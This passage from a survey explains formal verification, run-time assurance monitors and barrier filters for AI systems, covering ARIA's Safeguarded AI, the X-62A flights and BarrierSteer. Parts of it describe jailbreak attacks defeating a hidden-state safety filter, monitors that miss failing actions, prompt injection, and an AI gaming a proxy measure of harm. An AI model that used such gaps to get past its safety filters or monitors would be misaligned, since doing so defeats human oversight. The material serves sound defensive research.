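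No publicly known aircraft product has been approved on the basis of a proof about a neural network. The verifiers are maintained research tools, and a few are available commercially. In *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, Daggitt (2025) says that putting them into practice has been harder than expected, because engineers must connect them to other reasoning tools and keep many components consistent. Daggitt's tool, Vehicle, lets an engineer write a specification once and use it both to guide training and to check the trained network.

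### Language models

For language models, researchers first have to decide which changes to an input count as small, because a word can only be replaced by another word, not adjusted gradually like a pixel. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) reports that a complete definition of robustness for such discrete inputs is an open problem and that the main exact and bounding methods still apply only to small networks.

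One workaround uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the embeddings of a word and its synonyms and verify the whole region between them. They prove limits on how far the simpler networks used to interpret GPT-2 can deviate from the parts of it they stand in for. Verifiers cannot yet track the region through the full model, so Ladner and Althoff build a new region at each layer from sampled inputs. Their proofs therefore cover single layers and do not combine into a guarantee for the whole model.

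They also found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21 percent of cases. The model is not robust to synonym substitution on those inputs, so even a better verifier could not prove that it is.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the full GPT-2 model's most likely next token remains more likely than all 50,256 others under small changes to the input. The model has 124 million parameters. The method checks the top 20 candidates directly and uses a general bound for the rest. That bound relies on a measured estimate, doubled for safety, so the result is not a strict proof.

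The permitted changes are also tiny. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) tested GPT-2's attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, on prompts of 19 to 22 tokens. Its most favourable range covered changes of less than about 0.4 percent of a token vector's length.

Work on larger models has begun. In September 2026 the NeuralSAT team proposed ZonoGPT, a way to represent sets of values, intended for large GPT models. *CertMoE* (2026) adapts randomised smoothing to language models that send each token through only some of their parts. But no verifier has proved a useful property of a frontier model, and even a much faster verifier would have no formal definition of "harmful" to check.

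## Proofs about the software and world around a model

Because verifiers cannot handle frontier models, some researchers want to prove something about a model's actions rather than about the network itself. A program called a gatekeeper would allow an action the model proposes only when a proof shows that the action's consequences are acceptable. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe the general form of this idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The group includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex.

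### How an action passes or fails

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes the AI's surroundings mathematically and predicts what would follow from a given output. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, ideally a formal proof, that the output meets the specification in the world model. Such proofs would cover the consequences of an output, while proofs about network weights cover only how inputs relate to outputs. In simulations, aircraft following the collision-avoidance networks' advice came close to colliding, even though properties of that advice had been proven.

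Suppose an AI that balances an electricity grid proposes to switch off a gas plant for the next hour. The specification requires supply to cover demand. According to the world model, the remaining plants will deliver 800 megawatts, a wind farm will add between 150 and 250, and demand will lie between 880 and 940. In the worst case, supply is 950 and demand is 940, so the action passes. If the AI also proposes to switch off a 50-megawatt unit, worst-case supply falls to 900, so the verifier rejects the plan and returns a counterexample, an hour with little wind and high demand. The AI can then propose something else, or a simpler backup controller can take over.

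The model gives only ranges for wind and demand, with no probabilities inside them. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle this kind of ignorance as well as ordinary probability. A specification can then set a limit on risk. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, gives an example that amounts to

Pr[ ∃v: Harmed(v, W(AI)) and not Harmed(v, W(nothing)) ] < 10⁻⁴.

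The safety requirement compares what happens in the world model if the AI acts with what happens if it does nothing. The chance that the AI harms somebody who would otherwise have been unharmed must stay below 1 in 10,000. Under this requirement, an AI that fails to prevent a blackout has harmed nobody, because the blackout would have happened anyway.

For a real grid, finding the proof would be very hard, so the plan leaves the search to an AI. The AI has to deliver a certificate, and a small, human-verified program checks it, so nobody needs to trust the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. They consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough, and they place most testing and automated red-teaming (simulated attack) between levels 1 and 5.

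### The "only path" argument

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems*, whose subtitle calls such proofs "the only path to controllable AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match or surpass people across most intellectual work. They also want proof requirements built into the machines an AI might use. A data-centre chip would run only proof-carrying code, which is software with a formal proof that it meets a specification. Drones and DNA synthesisers would not operate without a proof of safety. Neural networks would help discover algorithms and write programs, but the powerful systems people deploy would mostly be conventional verified software.

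Tegmark and Omohundro start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states, so they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it. But no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Proofs are also easy to check. A proof checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes 300 lines of Python.

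The theorem supports less than the subtitle claims because it applies only to a description of a machine. A property that follows from the description can still fail in the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips. If the description is incomplete, the machine may also have properties that can't be proved from it. If a guarantee means a proof, it is nearly true by definition that no other approach guarantees safety. The more substantial claim, that a capable enough attacker will defeat everything short of a proof, is a forecast that the theorem doesn't establish.

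### Disputes about the world model

The best-known critics are Andrew Dickson, in a forum essay, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used software-testing library and attended the workshop where the group drafted its paper. Nora Ammann, a member of the group, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), and Omohundro added replies in the comments.

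Dickson objects that proofs work on systems of symbols with complete rules, such as programming languages, and that biology has no such rules. Proofs about the physical world would therefore cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of it. They would also need detailed data about starting conditions, such as the state of a patient's body.

Ammann replies that a world model has to be sound but need not be exact. A model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature can be right without predicting the temperature itself, and it needs less data about the starting point. To account for people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could contain a set of possible human behaviours, and that the verifier should check every one. Omohundro points out that engineers already simplify the world in this way. Chip designers, for example, follow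 rules that give strong guarantees about how a chip will behave.

As with interval arithmetic, though, bounds can be correct but too wide to prove anything. If the grid model allowed demand to be anywhere between zero and 2,000 megawatts, the model would almost certainly be correct, but the AI could never switch off a plant. Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound bounds can also be tight enough to be useful.

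DNA synthesis became the test case. Tegmark and Omohundro had written that an AI for biochemical design would synthesise only what was provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replied that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro then described a much easier task, in which a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences and the proof shows only that the machine cannot make anything else. Ammann suggested a third version, in which the verifier checks whether any protein encoded by a virus can get the virus into a human cell, and rejects the sequence if it might. This would also block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that the wider defence system around it is beyond current capabilities.

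Omohundro's version is the most realistic of the three because people settle the biological question before the proof begins. The proof then prevents an AI from bypassing the board's decision, but it cannot show that the decision was right.

Models can also be wrong in ways their designers did not foresee. If the wind farm delivers 100 megawatts when the model assumed at least 150, there may be a blackout even though the proof was valid. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can include the chance of such errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a property proven for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and one step an hour, that is 98 percent for a day but only 49 percent for 30 days. Proofs for short periods are therefore more useful, and Ammann suggests that operators renew them regularly. Somebody still has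 to estimate ε, because no proof supplies it.

Hatfield-Dodds concludes that the approach only moves the problem from the AI to the world model, and would prefer researchers to analyse threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. Ammann adds that a monitor can compare the world model's predictions with incoming data and switch to a backup when they diverge. Hatfield-Dodds likes the monitor but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That objection holds for "guaranteed" in the everyday sense, but a mathematical guarantee depends on its assumptions, and it is sensible to use a monitor to check whether they still hold.

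### Disputes about harm and precedent

Even a perfect world model would not define which outcomes count as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on countless facts about the recipient, and people disagree about borderline cases. Designers can substitute something measurable, but a capable AI may find ways to satisfy the measure without preventing the harm. The specification in the group's household-robot example includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans" without defining harm.

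Their main answer is to specify less. A rule for a self-driving car can require distances and speeds that avoid collisions, even though nobody can define what it means to recognize a pedestrian correctly. A rule can also be deliberately stricter than necessary. Ammann accepts this limit and does not consider the approach promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open. It suits electricity grids and supply chains better.

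Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the method is feasible, but argue that it is important because current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. Ammann argues in an essay that many narrow applications could together reduce the danger from advanced AI, for instance by making power grids and water supplies harder to attack. This is plausible for attacks on infrastructure, but it does not help with an AI that does harm by persuading people, and one commenter asked Ammann how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology.

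Strong guarantees about physical outcomes also have little precedent. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that its onboard software would run correctly, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely or that no transistor would fail. Dickson would find the proposal much more reasonable if it promised only rough estimates of failure rates.

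Ammann replies that a proof can offer something between certainty and a rough estimate, such as establishing that the probability of overheating is at most 1 percent, given the model. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as an encouraging precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison shows that good models save lives, but engineers made bridges safer without machine-checked proofs about whole bridges. Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and several funded projects were only starting.

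### ARIA's programme as a test

The largest of these projects is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple, its first director, designed it in 2024 to challenge three sceptical claims: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that an AI trained to meet such a specification could not compete economically, and that nobody would use such an AI even if it could compete. The work was divided into three technical areas. In the first, researchers would build languages and software for models, specifications and proofs. In the second, they would train a controller that had proven safety bounds and outperformed uncertified controllers in simulation. In the third, they would put such a system into real use, perhaps in an electricity grid or a clinical trial.

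Dalrymple also hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade companies and governments to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In his simplified game-theoretic model, agreeing to this could become an equilibrium if the work took less than 15 years and meanwhile yielded more than 5 percent of the value of unconstrained AI.

In November 2025 ARIA stopped the machine learning part, for which it had set aside £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities a dedicated team would have developed were likely to arrive anyway. He already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win the main award, and when he said so, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not just stop.

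ARIA next dropped a planned funding call for physical applications. The programme was meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer AI than a general chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Existing application projects continued, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry.

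Ammann took over as director and published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), in May. It redirects the £18 million to tools that let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, which is urgent because AI is getting better at cyberattacks.

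On its current programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break the results. As of early December 2026, ARIA had not announced the winners of an earlier call on the same subject. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

The programme has not settled the argument, because ARIA cancelled the experiments that would have tested the second and third claims. It is still unknown whether a certified controller could compete or whether a grid operator would use one. ARIA cited the speed of AI progress, not a failed attempt at proof, as its reason for the change. The programme now concentrates on software, where the critics already agreed that proofs work, and the gatekeeper for physical systems remains at the lowest level of use, published only.

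### Proofs in working software

Software suits formal proof because people designed its rules. ARIA's precedent is HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that ended about a decade ago. Its teams built vehicle software from formally verified components such as the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can reach which memory and devices. If it works as specified, an intruder who takes over one program cannot simply take over the rest. Ammann reports that the verified components withstood sustained attacks by hired testers on real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a crew.

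Those attacks are better evidence of a benefit than most formal methods have, because the testers could try things that the specification's writers had not considered. But Tegmark and Omohundro describe the work on seL4 as a "gargantuan effort", and the effort needed for a proof has historically grown steeply with the size of the system.

Amazon applies formal logic much closer to a language model, by checking the answers of a company's chatbot. Its automated reasoning checks have been generally available since August 2025 in Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) uses a mortgage lender as an example. The lender uploads its approval policy, and the system turns the policy into variables, such as credit score and down payment, and logical rules that connect them.

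Suppose one rule allows a conventional mortgage exactly when the down payment is at least 20 percent. A customer with a 10 percent down payment asks the chatbot whether they qualify, and it answers that they do. Language models translate the exchange into values for the variables, and a solver finds that these contradict the rule, so the result is "invalid". If the customer had not mentioned a down payment, the result would be "satisfiable", meaning the answer is true under some assumptions and false under others. The checks report problems but do not block anything, so the lender's program has to act on the result, for example by having the chatbot correct its answer.

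The logic is exact, but translating text into logic can introduce errors. AWS's documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, warns that accuracy depends on how well the language models turn ordinary sentences into variables. The rules can also be incomplete. In the documentation's example, the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" may pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The checks don't protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads.

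AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". Because that figure covers only correct responses, it doesn't show how many wrong ones get through. It also measures the checker rather than the effect on customers, who might receive fewer wrong answers or might trust the remaining wrong ones more.

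### Long proofs and short specifications

AI is removing much of the labour that kept software proofs rare. Ammann's 2025 essay reports that the best success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal problems at the level of school mathematics competitions, rose from 26 to 63 percent in a year. AI has since helped to prove a much harder result. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and released it on November 20, 2026 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities report that they certified it as correct the next day.

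Writing code has become faster as well. Ammann's thesis cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. But Ammann argues that the ability to verify code has not kept pace. Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro predicted in *Provably Safe AI* (2024) that within two years an AI tool might produce a formally verified industrial control program in an afternoon from a specification of the requirements.

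Many advocates now see that starting point as the bottleneck. Nobody has to read 17 million lines to trust the Riemann proof. A reader has to trust the checker and confirm that the theorem it checked is the one Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859, which takes a few lines to state. Most programs have no such agreed statement. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts a list, and specifies only that

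out[i] ≤ out[j] whenever i < j.

A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could prove at once that it does. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. This condition is well known for sorting, but the specification for a hospital's record system may lack a condition that nobody notices until something goes wrong.

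Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people must understand and check both. Tegmark and Omohundro also want people to do this step, with help from AI. Amazon's product has the same problem, because its results depend on how well customers define their policies. In June 2026, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced tools that help customers improve those policies.

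Some specifications are easy to get. When an AI translates an old program into a safer programming language, the old program can serve as the specification, and the proof has to show that the two programs behave alike. Dalrymple and colleagues would also ban certain kinds of security flaw, so that the new program does not inherit them. Developers can also settle for partial specifications. Hatfield-Dodds's testing library lets them state a single property that should always hold, then searches for inputs that violate it. This takes less work than a proof but gives less assurance. AI can also help by suggesting cases in which two possible specifications would give different results.

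Other obstacles remain even with a good specification. A buyer needs evidence that the proof applies to the program actually running, which signatures and attestation can provide. For physical systems, somebody still has to build the world model. If a neural network controls such a system, a direct proof may not be feasible, according to Ammann's thesis, which proposes training a second network to produce a certificate that is easier to check, such as a barrier function.

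## Safety filters and run-time assurance

Control engineers have long used a more modest gatekeeper than the one Dalrymple and colleagues propose. It checks the commands sent to one vehicle or machine whose motion can be described with equations, and it keeps a safe manoeuvre ready for when it rejects a command. Engineers call this run-time assurance because the checking happens while the system operates. The commands can come from a neural network, unfinished software or a human pilot.

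### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers try out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

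*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a small rover that must not hit anything. Its backup controller only brakes, as hard as possible. At speed v and maximum deceleration b, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so the backup can prevent a collision if the nearest obstacle is farther away than that.

Suppose the rover is moving at 4 m/s, can brake at 2 m/s², and is 4.3 metres from a wall. It needs 4 metres to stop. If the learned controller kept the same speed for another tenth of a second, the rover would be 3.9 metres from the wall and could no longer stop in time. The monitor therefore rejects the command, and the backup controller brakes, stopping the rover 0.3 metres from the wall.

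To turn this into a guarantee, let f(s, u) be the state that follows when the system is in state s and receives command u. Engineers look for a set R of recoverable states. R must contain no unsafe state, and the backup must never leave it:

if s ∈ R, then f(s, backup(s)) ∈ R.

The monitor lets the learned controller's command u through only if f(s, u) is also in R. A system that starts in R then stays there, because every command it follows, whether from the learned controller or the backup, keeps it in R. This argument covers all future steps, whereas the proofs about ACAS Xu's networks covered one advisory at a time.

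Engineers therefore have to prove that the backup can still save the system at the moment of switching, and that the monitor catches every command that would prevent it from doing so. They don't have to prove anything about the learned controller, so developers can retrain it without redoing the proof. Even if the controller issued random commands, the rover would not hit the wall, although it might never reach its destination.

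The backup is the hard part to design. When a system's equations and limits are linear, engineers can compute a suitable backup and monitor directly. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) points out that no direct method exists for nonlinear systems, and that this has limited the use of Simplex.

Mehmood and colleagues' version doesn't require the backup controller to be verified in advance. At each step, the backup proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the learned controller's choice and ends in a permanently safe state, such as a car parked at the roadside. The monitor simulates the sequence and accepts it only if every state along the way is safe. Otherwise, the system continues with the last sequence that passed. They prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, provided the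 monitor is correct and the system starts with one safe sequence. In a simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, neural networks flying without the monitor caused a collision. With the monitor, the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

A useful design also has to return control to the learned controller, since a monitor that rejected every action would be safe too. In the original Simplex architecture, the backup controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. Phan and colleagues return control when a simulation shows that the learned controller would not trigger another switch in the near future.

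### Control barrier functions

Simplex leaves the learned controller alone until the last recoverable moment and then takes over completely. A control barrier function allows an earlier and gentler correction. It is a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter accepts any command that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α·h.

The safety margin may shrink, but no faster than a rate proportional to the margin that remains. If a command would break this rule, the filter replaces it with the closest command that follows the rule.

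For a vehicle heading towards a wall, h can simply be the distance x. The rule then caps the approach speed at αx. With α = 0.5 per second, the cap is 5 m/s at 10 metres, so a driver who asks for 3 m/s gets it. At 4 metres, the same driver gets only 2 m/s. The vehicle never reaches the wall, because its distance is always at least x₀·e^(−αt), where x₀ is the starting distance. A driver who starts 10 metres away and always drives at the cap is 3.7 metres away after two seconds and 7 centimetres away after ten. The filter does not restrict driving away from the wall.

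This example assumes that the vehicle can change speed instantly. To follow the falling cap, a real vehicle has to decelerate at α²x, which is 2.5 m/s² at 10 metres. At 40 metres the cap is 20 m/s and the required deceleration is 10 m/s², about the limit for a car on a dry road. Farther out, the rule allows speeds at which the car cannot brake hard enough to stay under the cap. A valid barrier function has to account for the limits of brakes, engines and control surfaces, which is the hard part of designing one for a complicated machine.

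### The X-62A

The best-known test of run-time assurance with learned controllers used the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 on which the US Air Force Test Pilot School tries out experimental flight controls. In late 2022, the Air Force and DARPA let learned agents fly it. The Air Current reports that these flights relied on the aircraft's existing "safety trips", a system proven in the late 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot.

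The school upgraded the aircraft's computers for machine learning but left the safety trips unchanged. Its chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said every flight with the agents had counted as "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying.

Agents from two research programmes made 12 flights against simulated opponents in December 2022, according to The Aviationist. The dogfighting agents had learned through billions of simulated engagements. Their early simulations left out the aircraft's structural limits, so the developers added them before the real flights.

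In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The team could hardly have kept up that pace if each new version of an agent had needed its own safety proof.

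Kohler writes that the safety pilots never used their switch to disengage the AI during the dogfights. Air and Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the pilots on the preparatory flights never had to take control from the AI either. Neither account gives the number of automatic trips, which disengage an agent without pilot action, so the public record does not show how often the agents came close to a limit. The Air Force has also classified the results of the dogfights.

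In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced another series of test flights, in which its own agent flew the X-62A to evade simulated missiles. Students at the school flew more than 100 test points, and engineers could correct the agent and load a new version within hours. Pilots on board could again disengage the agent. The Aviationist's account does not give the number of safety trips or interventions.

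All these flights had a trained pilot as the final fallback, so they are weak evidence for how well the same monitor would protect an aircraft with nobody on board.

In September 2024 engineers tried a smoother filter on the same aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe how it works. The filter continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level 180-degree turn. Let h be the smallest safety margin along that predicted path. As long as h is not negative, the aircraft receives the blended command

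u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_backup, where λ = e^(−βh).

The constant β sets how early the filter begins to act. The value of λ rises from close to zero far from any limit, where the pilot has full control, to 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control. Because the aircraft can fly the backup turn, the filter never issues a command the aircraft can't follow.

A test pilot then tried to break the limits. The filter completed all 14 test points in five flights. In one test, the aircraft stayed between its 18,700-foot floor and 22,700-foot ceiling, and the pilot kept partial control throughout. The load on the pilot exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the real actuators behave in a more complicated way than the filter's equations describe. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near an altitude limit while the pilot kept trying to fly past it.

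Singletary and colleagues attribute both problems to design choices they could change. A human flew all the tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation of the X-62A in which the same kind of filter supervised a neural network. Singletary also runs a company that turns such filters into products.

### Uses in service and their standards

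F-16s carry an automatic collision avoidance system, a filter that supervises their human pilots. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. Singletary and colleagues describe ground collisions as the leading cause of F-16 deaths, partly because pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns. According to Air and Space Forces Magazine, the system has saved lives. This is the best evidence of a measured benefit from run-time assurance, but it comes from aircraft flown by people, and no comparable record exists for learned controllers.

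The voluntary industry standard ASTM F3269, first published in 2017, describes how to add a monitor and a backup to a complex aircraft function that does not suit the usual certification methods. *GURU* (2026) also cites work on spacecraft, and a process standard for learned aircraft components that the engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still developing.

For cars, the best-known safety envelope is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017 and uses in its own driving software. One of its rules sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

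d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c).

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at c, the hardest braking considered possible. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, during which it may still accelerate at a, and then brakes at b or harder. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and c = 8 m/s², the minimum distance is about 40 metres. If engineers assume that the rear car will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the minimum distance drops to 22 metres.

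Such numbers determine how cautious the car is, and the formula cannot provide them. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the assumptions that such a safety model should cover but does not set their values. RSS is also designed only to keep the car from causing a collision, so another driver can still run into it.

These envelopes cover the next few seconds. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters mainly check that the car will not collide with anything, that it will stay on the road and that it can physically perform the manoeuvre. A car can pass all these checks and still take a route on which it cannot complete its journey.

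### Checking learned certificates

A barrier function is easy to find for a wall but hard to find for a drone in gusty wind, so researchers train neural networks to serve as barrier functions. They also train networks to serve as Lyapunov functions, which show that a system settles down. Like the energy of a pendulum with friction, a Lyapunov function is zero at rest, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves. A trained network may have these properties at every tested point but lack them in between.

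Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, show how the verifier that won the 2026 competition can close this gap. Let f give the next state, π the controller's command and V the learned Lyapunov function. The engineer combines all three into a single function,

F(x) = V(f(x, π(x))) − (1 − κ)·V(x),

and tries to prove that F is never positive, which means that V falls by at least a share κ at every step. The verifier can handle only box-shaped sets of states, while the region in which the system settles usually has a curved edge, given by V(x) = ρ. The engineer therefore has the verifier prove, for each state in a surrounding box, that either the state lies outside the region or V falls and the next state is still in the box. A barrier function needs a similar check: each state in the box is either already unsafe or allows some command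 that satisfies the barrier rule. Where its bounds are too loose, the verifier cuts the box into smaller ones.

The systems are small. The worked examples have one or two state variables, and the largest system for which Li and colleagues mention a result is a drone that moves only in a vertical plane and has six. Dividing the range of each of the six variables into ten parts gives a million boxes. A drone that moves in all directions has twelve variables, and the same division would give a trillion boxes. The verifier avoids many of these by dividing only where necessary. Certified training also made the planar drone's controller five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

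### When the conditions fail

A filter requires the state of the system, a model of how commands will change that state, and a fallback that still works. Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers can observe the full state, but a car has to estimate it from cameras and other sensors. If its software misses a pedestrian, the monitor calculates the braking distance to the next obstacle on its list and detects no problem. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses this by extending the approach to perception, where learned and safety components work together.

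The equations can also become wrong during use. On ice that halves the available deceleration, the rover needs 8 metres to stop instead of 4, and a monitor that still uses the old figure will switch too late. A fallback may also not exist. A car can usually pull over and stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest having aircraft fly in non-intersecting circles until a person can step in.

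### Language models behind a filter

Language models can meet these conditions when they steer a machine. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes barrier filters that correct a model's commands before they reach the motors. The proof concerns the machine's position and speed, so it holds whether the command came from a language model or a joystick.

Agents that act through text and software are harder to supervise. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats adapting Simplex to these agents' reasoning errors as an open question. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial advice from language models, borrows the separation between an untrusted adviser and an independent check but explicitly does not claim the formal guarantee. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) takes a similar approach to agents that change cloud infrastructure and describes the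 resulting assurance as probabilistic.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a 1-billion-parameter language model to act as both monitor and backup. The model learned by trial and error in a simulator to estimate how close an agent would come to failure even while doing its best to avoid it. In one test, the model steered a simulated car using a written description of the scene and reached the goal safely in 77.3 percent of runs, compared with 39.5 percent for GPT-5 prompted to do the same job and 85.2 percent for a filter that knew the car's exact position.

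These results are poor for a backup, though they would be good for a learned driver. The monitor flagged only 56 percent of the actions from which its own backup went on to fail. Simplex requires engineers to prove only that the backup can recover from any state the monitor allows, and here that was often false. The method also needs a simulator that reports failures reliably, which many agent tasks don't have.

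*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies a barrier to a language model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes inside one of its layers for each token. The researchers trained a small network b to be positive for hidden states from harmless answers and negative for those from harmful ones. If b is negative while the model is writing, the program shifts the hidden state just enough to satisfy the same rule that keeps the vehicle from the wall, with b in place of the distance. This takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token.

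The table shows the percentage of attacks that produced a harmful answer. The training data came from applying the nine standard attack methods to other harmful requests. The adaptive attack was new and searches for weaknesses in the defended model.

| Model | Standard attacks, no filter | Standard attacks, with filter | Adaptive attack, no filter | Adaptive attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
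| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 19.5 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 |
| Ministral, 8 billion | 51.2 | 0.8 | 74.0 | 19.6 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 6.1 | 1.3 | 72.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion | 23.9 | 0.7 | 62.0 | 24.8 |

The filter nearly eliminated the attacks it had trained on, but more than half of the adaptive attacks on Gemma still worked. Most of the scores support Tran and colleagues' claim that the filter preserves the models' usefulness, but Qwen2's score on school mathematics problems fell from 24.9 to 13.0 percent. Raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 strengthened the filter and cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on Qwen2 to 12.7 percent, but it also made the model refuse 60 percent of a set of harmless requests, up from 29 percent.

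A language model suits this method better than an aircraft does in one respect, because a program can read the model's hidden state exactly. The method's other conditions are harder to meet. Tran and colleagues have no equations for how the hidden state changes, so they estimate the change from the last two tokens. They derive the boundary of the safe set from labelled examples, and an attacker can look for harmful answers that fall inside the set. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem applies to the hidden states and gives no worst-case guarantee for the text.

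Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, replace the rough estimate of motion with equations for the transformer and keep the model a fixed distance from the edge of the safe set. They prove that this margin holds under certain conditions and tested the method in simulations on a small transformer. The margin helps if the edge is slightly misplaced, but not if the classifier places harmful text deep inside the safe set.

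## Constraints and feedback controllers inside training

A safety filter corrects commands while a machine is running, but engineers can also apply control methods earlier, while a model is still learning. Machine learning has adopted two such methods. One limits the average penalty a model's behaviour incurs, and the other adjusts how closely a language model must stay to its starting point.

### A limit on expected cost

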